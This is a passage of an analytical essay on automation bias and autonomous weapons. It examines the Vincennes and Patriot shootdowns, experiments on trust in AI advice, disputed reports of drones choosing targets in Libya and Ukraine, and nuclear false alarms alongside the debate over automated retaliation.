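It is unclear whether a correct reading would have saved the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data. General George Crist thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the report had decided the outcome, because the plane was still approaching from a partly military airfield and had not answered any warnings. Crowe had initially told the public that the plane was diving,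 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

The Aegis system on the Vincennes measured the airliner's height, speed and course correctly, but people had to work out what kind of plane it was. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do, and write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. The official inquiry doesn't support that account. The crew overrode a correct measurement without knowing it, which is different from considering a machine's advice and turning it down.

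### Patriot in 2003

A clearer case of misplaced trust occurred during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot air-defence system's software classified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on radar, and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot units shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but crews in Iraq faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. Two of the 11 American engagements destroyed a friendly aircraft, though this was only about one mistake per 20,000 flights. The equipment for exchanging identification codes also worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises.

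After the shootdowns, the army psychologist Hawley led a study of the crews' performance. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he traces their trust in the system to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but trainers did not tell the crews. Patriot's culture emphasised reacting quickly and "trusting the system without question". In the Tornado case, the crew had less than ten seconds to decide.

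The F/A-18 is a less clear example of automation bias, because the officer involved believed the software's false report but did not decide to fire. After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before Patriot fired. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), electromagnetic interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". He wanted only to prepare for an attack, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker locked on to the F/A-18.

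Patriot's main job was to stop ballistic missiles. Despite these failures, crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. Slower, more manual operation might have saved the two aircraft but let some of the missiles through.

### Testing the two biases

Accident reports show how these errors happen but not how often, because nobody investigates the many occasions when a crew rightly trusts a machine. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants had to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

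After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant completed ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. The last five were harder because part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI or a human analyst, and said that the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The advice was right or wrong at random.

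In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed it when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
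| Changed it when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |

The paper's summary tables show overall rates of changing answers about twice as high, at 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, with no explanation for the discrepancy between the two sets of figures. In both sets, cadets changed their answers roughly 40 percent less often than the public.

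Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, partly because they considered how well the adviser had been tested. But in this experiment the "extensively" tested adviser was as likely to be wrong as the untested one, so the cadets were responding only to a claim about reliability. Considering test results would be sensible in an army where they were real, but the cadets would presumably have responded the same way to a manufacturer's false claim.

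People also changed their answers about as often whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a human. Cadets did so 6.5 percent of the time after AI advice and 6.1 percent after human advice. For the public, the figures were 12.1 and 11.1 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment may be measuring how readily people take advice from anyone, rather than a particular tendency to follow machines.

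The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and infer that people discount good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four-ninths of those rounds, would produce about 524 trials with advice, and they count 516. There were two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so it should have contradicted the cadet's first answer in only about half of those trials. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the two agreed. If it does, the 45 percent is a very poor measure of aversion, because a cadet who identified the plane correctly, heard the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected good advice.

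### Were the cadets less biased, or just better at the task?

The cadets may have resisted wrong advice simply because they were better at recognising the planes. In practice, the public scored barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Somebody who is guessing has little to lose by following a second opinion, so some of the reported automation bias may have been a reasonable response to not knowing the answer.

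To try to allow for this, Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and people's background in AI and attitudes to it, and looked only at the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong. They estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. This is evidence that skill was not the whole explanation. But a practice score out of five, from rounds without time pressure, is a rough measure of skill, so adjusting for it probably removes only part of skill's effect.

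Their preferred explanation, that military training and education about AI helped, has a similar weakness. Cadets scored much higher than the public on background in AI, but in the same analysis that score did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Some other part of a West Point education may have helped, or the academy may attract people who are harder to sway.

The surveys were also taken three years apart, which complicates the comparison. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. They are right, but such knowledge might affect how willing people are to believe an AI. Many people used chatbots for the first time between 2022 and 2025 and saw them make mistakes. Students at ordinary American universities in 2025 would have been a better comparison group than young people from nine countries in 2022.

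Even a perfect comparison would leave out much of what happened on the Vincennes. The cadets were not under fire, and they took part for a bonus of 0.1 percent of the points in a course. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, such as the one that may have preceded the attack on the school in Minab.

### Advice about whether to kill

In two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants advised by a robot had to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation that left them uncertain. They reversed their identifications when the robot disagreed, even though its disagreement was random. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen. Participants trusted the most humanlike virtual robot only modestly more than the least humanlike.

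These participants seem to have been more easily swayed than the cadets, perhaps because they had less evidence to judge by. In the easier West Point rounds, the cadets could check the plane against a guide. Someone looking at an ambiguous figure has nothing to check it against, and may reasonably treat the robot's answer as a second opinion if nobody has said that it disagrees at random. Staff judging whether somebody is a fighter often have nothing to check against either.

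People sound more sceptical when the advice is openly about morality. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, participants with a robot adviser often questioned whether it understood right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following it blindly. But people's stated reasons are weak evidence of what influenced them, and the air-threat adviser on the Vincennes didn't think he was being credulous either. The scepticism may also not carry over to targeting software, which usually presents its output as information about a vehicle or a building. An officer who wouldn't let a computer decide whether a man deserves to die might still accept its classification of him as a combatant.

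There is little evidence about serving officers. Kahn and colleagues cite surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, in which some military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how it should be used. Those surveys measured attitudes rather than mistakes. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population, but its participants were students. They recommend repeating it with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers, who might do better because of their experience or worse because their training predates AI.

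### Why accurate software can make people worse at checking

Automation bias tends to be stronger when the software is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors from this bias with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Someone who checks 1,000 recommendations and finds only one mistake will probably check the next 1,000 less carefully.

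More accurate software can let fewer mistakes through even when officers check it less carefully, so their trust in it isn't enough reason for armies to prefer worse software. Suppose a program gets 100 of 1,000 recommendations wrong and a wary officer catches 80 of the mistakes, so 20 get through. A better version gets only ten wrong, but the officer has come to trust it and catches just two. The share of mistakes caught has fallen from 80% to 20%, but the number that get through has fallen from 20 to eight.

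The danger comes when conditions change. If a new kind of camouflage causes the better version to get 100 wrong again, an officer who still catches only a fifth of the mistakes will let 80 through. Something similar may have happened with Patriot. Hawley says the army was complacent about the system after the 1991 Gulf War, despite the failure at Dhahran. In 2003 it used Patriot's automatic mode while many friendly aircraft were flying in the area.

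### Training, time and displays

After the 2003 shootdowns, the army's own investigators criticised Patriot training for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgment. Crews could set up the system and run through its procedures quickly, but had little practice in noticing when it was wrong. The West Point results are consistent with better training helping, but Hawley's experience is less encouraging. In 2005 and 2006 his team watched a unit prepare for a trial of new Patriot software, written partly to prevent more friendly fire. The unit completed its training events without reaching the required performance, and mistaken engagements like those of 2003 were still too common in the trial.

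By 2017 the army had added such cases to its training and was teaching operators to question the system's classifications, but it had not made the training much longer. Hawley argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, regardless of the rules on human control. He also doubted that any training could make people reliable at watching a system for hours, then stepping in within seconds. These are the judgments of one expert with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, and a controlled trial might show that some kinds of training work better than he expects.

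More time helps only if people use it to check independent evidence. On the Vincennes, the officer advising the captain needed only a glance at his console to see that the plane was climbing. Officers reviewing a name from Lavender might do no better in 10 minutes than in 20 seconds if they have only the software's output to read.

Displays can make that evidence easier to see. The large screens that the Vincennes's captain relied on could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended finding a way to mark aircraft as ascending or descending. Equipment that kept querying the airliner as it moved might have prevented the mistaken F-14 identification. With Patriot, the controls were also a problem. Hawley says that automatic mode was almost all-or-nothing and gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement.

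The software's explanations are not a reliable substitute for a separate source. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which G. Romeo and D. Conti found that the most effective designs encourage users to verify the advice themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A useful design for targeting might show an analyst the latest satellite image before showing the software's assessment of it.

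Armies can also require more human approval, as an army briefing recommended soon after the 2003 shootdowns. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the briefing advised crews to operate Patriot manually and avoid "autonomous fire units". After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force went further and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask for permission. Patriot units fired no more missiles in that campaign, and no more ballistic missiles came, so there is no evidence from it of how the delay would have affected the defence.

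## Has a weapon already killed people whom no person chose?

Landmines have killed people whom no person chose for more than a century. It is harder to say whether a weapon that uses AI to pick targets has done the same. A Russian drone in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia probably killed three people in July 2026 after software had chosen what to attack, although the software does not seem to have chosen those people. A Ukrainian test near Bakhmut would be a clearer example, but the only evidence for it is one drone maker's account. In the most famous case, from Libya, it isn't clear that an autonomous attack took place.

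Such cases are difficult to prove because a witness can see a drone hit a truck but not who or what picked the truck. Many drones can strike targets picked by either a person or software. As the researcher Zachary Kallenborn put it, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." Investigators need the drone's software, a record of the flight or honest testimony from the crew. They also have to show that the drone, rather than another weapon, caused the deaths.

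### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-recognised government went on the offensive against troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of the arms embargo, reported that drones had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. The panel wrote that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. Rešlová reprints the passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study for law students.

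Several news outlets took this to mean that killer robots might have hunted people for the first time. But the panel wrote that ordinary armed drones "or" autonomous weapons had attacked the convoys and troops, without specifying which weapon hit what. It also wrote that the weapons had "remotely engaged" their targets, which more naturally describes a person attacking from a distance. And a drone that can attack without a radio link may still have had one during the attacks.

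KPBS (2021) pointed out that the panel did not explicitly report any deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. A widely read article in The Verge, also reprinted by Rešlová, linked the drones to "significant casualties" among Haftar's forces, but in the panel's text that phrase seems to refer to the forces' Pantsir air-defence systems. People may well have died in those vehicles, but the panel credited ordinary and autonomous drones together with defeating them. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, noted that the fighting also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it even harder to attribute deaths to one weapon.

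Turkey denied that the drones had chosen their own targets. In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021), unnamed military sources say that Kargu-2s were used in Libya several times and flew to the target area by themselves, but that operators on the ground then decided what to strike. The manufacturer, STM, also denied the claim, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then Turkey's senior defence procurement official, says that Turkey had the technology to field such a capability but did not use it that way.

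All of them had reasons to deny it, and STM had advertised that the drone's onboard machine learning could respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc." Kallenborn thought the UN report "heavily implies" that the attack used this feature. McDonald accepted that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but did not think anyone had shown that it did. McDonald's reading seems better, because the panel's wording fits both a drone that attacked autonomously and one that was only capable of doing so.

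### "Terminator" mode near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026 *New Scientist* published a much more direct claim, under a headline that the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) lists as "Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time". The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the founder of a Ukrainian drone company, who spoke at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy organised.

According to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, Kokhanovskyy said that ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a section of the front in about ten minutes. They then switched to what he called "Terminator" mode, in which they were to attack anything their recognition software picked out. The operators received no video and could not intervene. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." The testers later sent piloted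 drones to inspect the area and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Nobody has published a recording of the attack or any other direct proof, as another Ukrainian outlet, 24 Kanal, points out. The testers inferred the deaths from what the piloted drones showed later. That inference is reasonable if the area was quiet and somebody had looked at it shortly beforehand, but this was an active front, where artillery and ordinary drones also killed soldiers and destroyed trucks. The inspection also doesn't account for all ten drones. Some may have hit the same truck, crashed or attacked something the inspectors didn't recognise as a target.

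The date is uncertain too. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) gives mid-2024, which is two years before the announcement. But Glavcom places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the large one around Bakhmut was in 2023. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a smaller counterattack or rounded the date.

He also had a commercial interest in the story, because he makes drones. When journalists asked whether he wanted to use fully autonomous interceptors, he said he would like to very much. On the other hand, the Ukrainian government officially opposes such attacks, so it would be odd for him to invent one at its embassy's event. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* calls his account the most compelling evidence yet of such killings, while Small Wars Journal treats it as unconfirmed. Both descriptions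 are fair, because this is the only one of the three cases in which someone associated with the weapon says that software picked out people and killed them, but his account is the only evidence outsiders have.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

There is much more physical evidence about the Russian drone that exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The news site Meduza (2026) summarises the *New York Times* investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. They said the drone had flown in a group of about six, none of them transmitting radio signals. The drones carried cameras and small commercial computers but no antennas to communicate with an operator.

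This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drones. But it doesn't show by itself that software chose a target, because a drone can also fly to a fixed point without a radio link, as cruise missiles do. For evidence of that, the investigation relied on the experts' examination of one drone's unencrypted computer. They said it held terrain images for navigation and code showing what kinds of objects the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

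Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones of this kind, and the reporters photographed the computers inside. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The officials were describing an enemy's weapon, and Russia has not confirmed their account. Still, the missing antennas, the radio silence and the code all support their account, and investigators had found similar wreckage before the attack. These drones could probably select their own targets, and it is fairly likely that the fatal one was doing so.

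Accounts differ on what the operators had already chosen. Meduza writes that an operator programs the drone to fly towards a specific target, such as a petrol station, and the software then picks an object there. The Insider also writes that the operators chose a specific station. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* says they sent it only to the "general vicinity". *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) says they programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and concludes that they "selected a target category, not a victim".

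All four rely largely on the same investigation, so they are not independent sources, and some of their differences may come from loose paraphrase. In all the more detailed summaries, the operators picked the station. If so, people chose a civilian site in a city and software selected which part of it to hit.

The software apparently did not choose the three victims either. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded before reaching its target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that civilians were sheltering nearby. A person steering the drone by video might have avoided the building, or might also have hit it. The deaths are strong evidence that sending such a weapon into a city is dangerous, but not that a machine singled out people to kill.

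### How jamming removes the operator

Both sides in Ukraine have a practical reason to let drones choose targets. A remote pilot needs one radio signal to send commands to the drone and another to receive its video. The enemy can jam both by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 5 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 500 m from it, the jammer's signal at the drone is 100 times as strong. Since jammers often protect the places that drones attack, the pilot tends to lose control in the last seconds of the attack.

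A limited remedy is for the pilot to mark a target while the link still works and let software follow it the rest of the way, so a person still chooses the target. According to Meduza, this kind of tracking is the only use of machine vision in attacks that either side has so far adopted on a large scale. Charter 97, another outlet that relays *New York Times* reporting, describes Ukrainian units starting to use jam-resistant drones that finish their attacks this way.

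But if jamming begins before the pilot can see a target, the pilot has nothing to mark. The drone can turn back, hit a point chosen before launch, or search for a target itself. Jamming of satellite navigation is another reason to make drones more autonomous. International Business Times reports that Ukrainian intelligence thought one Russian model compared its camera images with stored pictures of the terrain to cope with such jamming. A drone that already navigates with a camera and a computer mainly needs different software to look for targets as well.

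Outlook India points out that a drone that resists jamming isn't necessarily autonomous, since it could fly to an area alone and still wait for a person to approve the target. But approval requires a connection. Some crews trail a fibre-optic cable behind the drone, which can't be jammed but limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Jamming therefore makes autonomous attack more attractive, but it isn't the only option.

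The link that would let a person stop an attack would also send back video of it, so attacking without that link removes much of the evidence. The testers near Bakhmut therefore had to send other drones to find out what had happened. Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes a similar point, that nobody can verify what a drone saw on a jammed mission.

Software can also take over smaller parts of an attack. Firstpost, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes a 2025 night mission in which three Ukrainian drones flew to a Russian position and coordinated among themselves when to strike. People had picked the position, so the software controlled the timing but not the choice of target.

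### What Ukraine's rules require

Kokhanovskyy said that Ukraine had not used "Terminator" mode widely because the defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Speakers at the press event said that a person must take part in identifying and confirming the target, while AI may help with everything before that, Glavcom reports. The rule apparently applies even when a drone intercepts a Russian attack drone, which has nobody aboard. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, an officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment that did not take part in the test, said that his unit always keeps an operator involved.

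These descriptions come from people at a press event rather than from a published regulation, so the ban's exact wording and any exceptions are unclear. If the ban was in force during the Bakhmut test, either the testers broke it or somebody granted an exemption.

The ban may also be weakening. Kokhanovskyy said the government was discussing looser restrictions with defence companies. According to Meduza, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. Such tests seem to conflict with a rule that a person must confirm every target, unless the rule exempts experiments.

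### From mines to cameras

If a weapon only has to kill someone whom nobody individually selected, mines did so long before any of these cases. Radar-seeking drones such as Israel's Harpy go further because they search for targets. A Harpy can circle an area for up to nine hours, waiting for an air-defence radar to switch on. Its user may not know which radar it will hit or who will be standing beside that radar. The UN panel listed a Harpy and the Kargu-2 in the same table of weapons it identified in Libya, and called both "loitering munitions", the usual term for drones that wait over an area before attacking. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations noted that armies had used such weapons for some time, and wondered why the Kargu-2 was getting so much attention, according to bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat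 drone’*.

The newer drones differ from earlier weapons mainly in what they search for. A Harpy searches for radar signals, which very few civilians emit. As Kallenborn told The Verge, a child walking down the street won't have a powerful radar in a backpack, but software that recognises people by camera might mistake the child for a soldier. Cameras do have an advantage over a mine's pressure plate, because they can distinguish a truck from a person. But unlike a mine, which stays in place, a drone in the mode Kokhanovskyy described searches for people.

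Such drones are also cheap. Meduza puts the price of the computers found in Zaporizhzhia at a few hundred dollars each, so an army that trusted the software, or didn't mind its mistakes, could use it on very large numbers of drones.

If the Ukrainian investigators are right about Zaporizhzhia, Russia sent an autonomous weapon to attack propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, and nobody could call it back. Russia would then also have dropped the usual limits on these weapons, such as keeping them away from civilians and under close supervision.

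## Should computers have any part in launching nuclear missiles?

Nuclear forces could hardly do without computers, which already detect missiles, combine data from many sensors and carry orders. But the record of false alarms gives strong reasons not to let computers decide whether to launch, although people haven't always handled the warnings well either.

### From a warning to a launch order

A state that wants to retaliate against a nuclear attack has to detect what may be missiles (warning), work out whether they are real and how many there are (assessment), decide what to do, and send the order to its forces.

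Computers do much of the first job. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by U.S. senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), explains that American satellites looked for the heat of a rocket engine and compared it with earlier Soviet launches. Radars then looked for the missile itself. Sunlight might look like a hot engine to a satellite, but it won't show up as a solid object on radar. Computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts.

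People took over when the data were ambiguous. Duty officers held a conference call, and if the threat seemed possible, they held a second one with more senior officers. A third kind of call would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever needed one. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 first-stage calls about possible threats to North America, or about two a week. None of the threats was an attack. Because real attacks were so rare, a warning was weak evidence of one, just as a classifier's flag is weak evidence that someone is a fighter in a town with few fighters.

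### How little time there is

The strongest reason to automate more is lack of time. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) note in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched missile about 15. They quote an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch.

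Detection and assessment take up part of that time. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military assistant, to say that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon. He found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Radar had picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

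Besides missile speed, the expectation of losing its missiles or leaders in the first strike puts pressure on a government to launch on warning, before any warhead lands. A government that expects enough weapons to survive can wait. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, argues that the Soviet Union planned to wait, partly because its radars could not detect missiles early enough to launch on warning. According to one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers were expected to survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

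### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States because a test scenario had got into the live warning display. Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to the White House in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at other command posts noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally but showed no missiles. They judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

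By then fighters had taken off, as had the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not on board. Brown told President Carter that nobody had raised the nuclear forces' alert level, but Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown wrote his secret memo closer to the event, but he was defending a system he was responsible for.

The following summer's alarms came from a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts, in the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some zeros to twos. On 3 June 1980, at about 2:26 a.m., the screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, then many more eighteen seconds later. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. According to the Department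 of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, the screen showed 2,020 missiles six minutes after the first warning. The Pentagon's screen later showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

Officers doubted the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and command posts were seeing different attacks. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, but GAO later told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both may be right. Crews can start a bomber's engines without being close to launching it, but each mistaken step toward launch makes the next one easier.

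The response was also slow. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023), Podvig's website, reconstructs the night from declassified documents and finds that the Pentagon had no good reason to call the more senior conference, since everyone already thought the data were wrong. That call led to further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The alarm lasted 32 minutes, slightly longer than a land-based missile would have taken to arrive.

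Software could have made the officers' checks too. A program can compare NORAD's count with the satellites' and reject an attack that appears on only one of them. But it is hard to anticipate which checks the program will need. After 3 June, programmers installed software to recognise the same error if it recurred. When it did, on 6 June, the software didn't catch it at once, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

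One false alarm from this period is hard to date. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, recalled that Odom woke him at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places this in November 1979, and Kimball in June 1980. June fits the hour and leaves more time for three calls, but Brzezinski attributed the alarm to an exercise tape, which fits November.

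### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker that checked its warnings. In *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001) think the satellite had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds above missile fields in Montana. The satellite's designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb such reflections. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted like mirrors.

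Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had flaws. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar, which he trusted more, showed nothing unusual.

People often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) praises his judgment but disputes that claim. The computer had probably already sent the alarm up the chain of command, where at least three more levels would have assessed it. Even if all of them had believed it, Soviet procedure would have called for preparing the forces and then waiting for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. This account is more convincing than the popular one, though much of the evidence comes from memoirs and interviews, and nobody knows how leaders would have behaved when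 frightened.

Petrov's rule about five missiles was also a guess about American plans. It would have helped less in January 1995, when Russian radars detected a single research rocket from Norway that looked like an American submarine's missile. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that one missile could have been a plausible first move, because a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could have blinded the radars before a larger attack. They think Russian leaders were reassured mainly by satellites that showed no launches from the American missile fields. In both cases, a second type of sensor was at least as valuable as an officer who stayed calm.

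### How automatic was Perimeter?

Soviet leaders who planned to wait for explosions before retaliating had to worry that the first ones would kill them. Perimeter partly addressed this problem by using rockets that could transmit launch orders directly to missile silos after an attack had destroyed the normal chain of command.

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders died. Podvig describes a longer procedure, in which the leadership would first have to issue a preliminary command that activated the system without ordering a launch. A reserve command post could then order a launch, but only after confirming nuclear explosions and the loss of both the leadership and the main command centre.

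Sources disagree about whether anyone at that post still had a choice. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a crisis after warning the enemy. Podvig says the idea lacked support among the leadership and the system never operated in this mode. The National Security Archive calls Perimeter semi-automatic, with a few officers in a deep bunker able to launch the rockets. These later accounts are more detailed than Blair's, and Podvig's is the best supported because he uses Soviet documents. But he accepts that no outsider knows how much freedom the officers had.

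The United States once had similar rockets for transmitting orders. According to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*, a person would still have had to decide to use them.

Perimeter could even have made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader who trusts that retaliation will follow his death has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. A human could make the decision to retaliate without losing this benefit, as long as the order gets through reliably and weapons survive to carry it out.

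### The case for automatic retaliation

Lowther and McGiffin propose a system that would go further than Perimeter. The president would decide in advance how to respond to different attacks, and artificial intelligence would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. They argue that an enemy that believes it can strike before the president reacts may be tempted to try, and that an automatic response would remove the temptation. They acknowledge that their proposal will remind readers of *Dr. Strangelove* and *WarGames*.

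Their proposal is more cautious than its title. They list three alternatives: weapons better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on good intelligence, and putting the enemy under the same time pressure in the hope of an arms-control agreement. They admit that AI's failures are "numerous" and that it cannot learn from repeated nuclear wars as a program learns from repeated games of Go. They also say their main concern is not which option America chooses.

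O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". The false alarms are a good part of the case against it, since a faster computer can shorten the decision but cannot extend a radar's range or stop a cloud from reflecting sunlight. Odom had made a related objection to launching quickly on electronic warning in 1979. He thought the sensors were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack, and that the retaliation would hit empty Soviet silos (National Security Archive, 2019).

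Delay has risks too, because a government that waits may be unable to respond at all. That is a serious problem for a country whose weapons and leaders are easy to destroy. But Lowther and McGiffin's own first alternative, making more weapons able to survive an attack, addresses it without relying on a perfect warning system.

Even a small risk of a false launch becomes large over the life of such a system. If the chance is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one false launch in n years is

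1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 30, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The 1% is only an illustration, since the machine doesn't exist and nobody has measured its real risk. To keep the 30-year risk down to 1%, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 3,000. Soviet designers reportedly set a stricter standard, requiring unauthorised launches to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

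It would be very hard to show that a machine met even the looser standard. If testers relied only on its record in service, they would need about 9,000 years without a false launch to be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below one in 3,000. Simulations would be much faster, but they would test only the conditions that somebody had thought to include. The Soviet designers, for example, had apparently not thought of the alignment of sun and clouds that caused the 1983 false alarm.

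### Promises of human control

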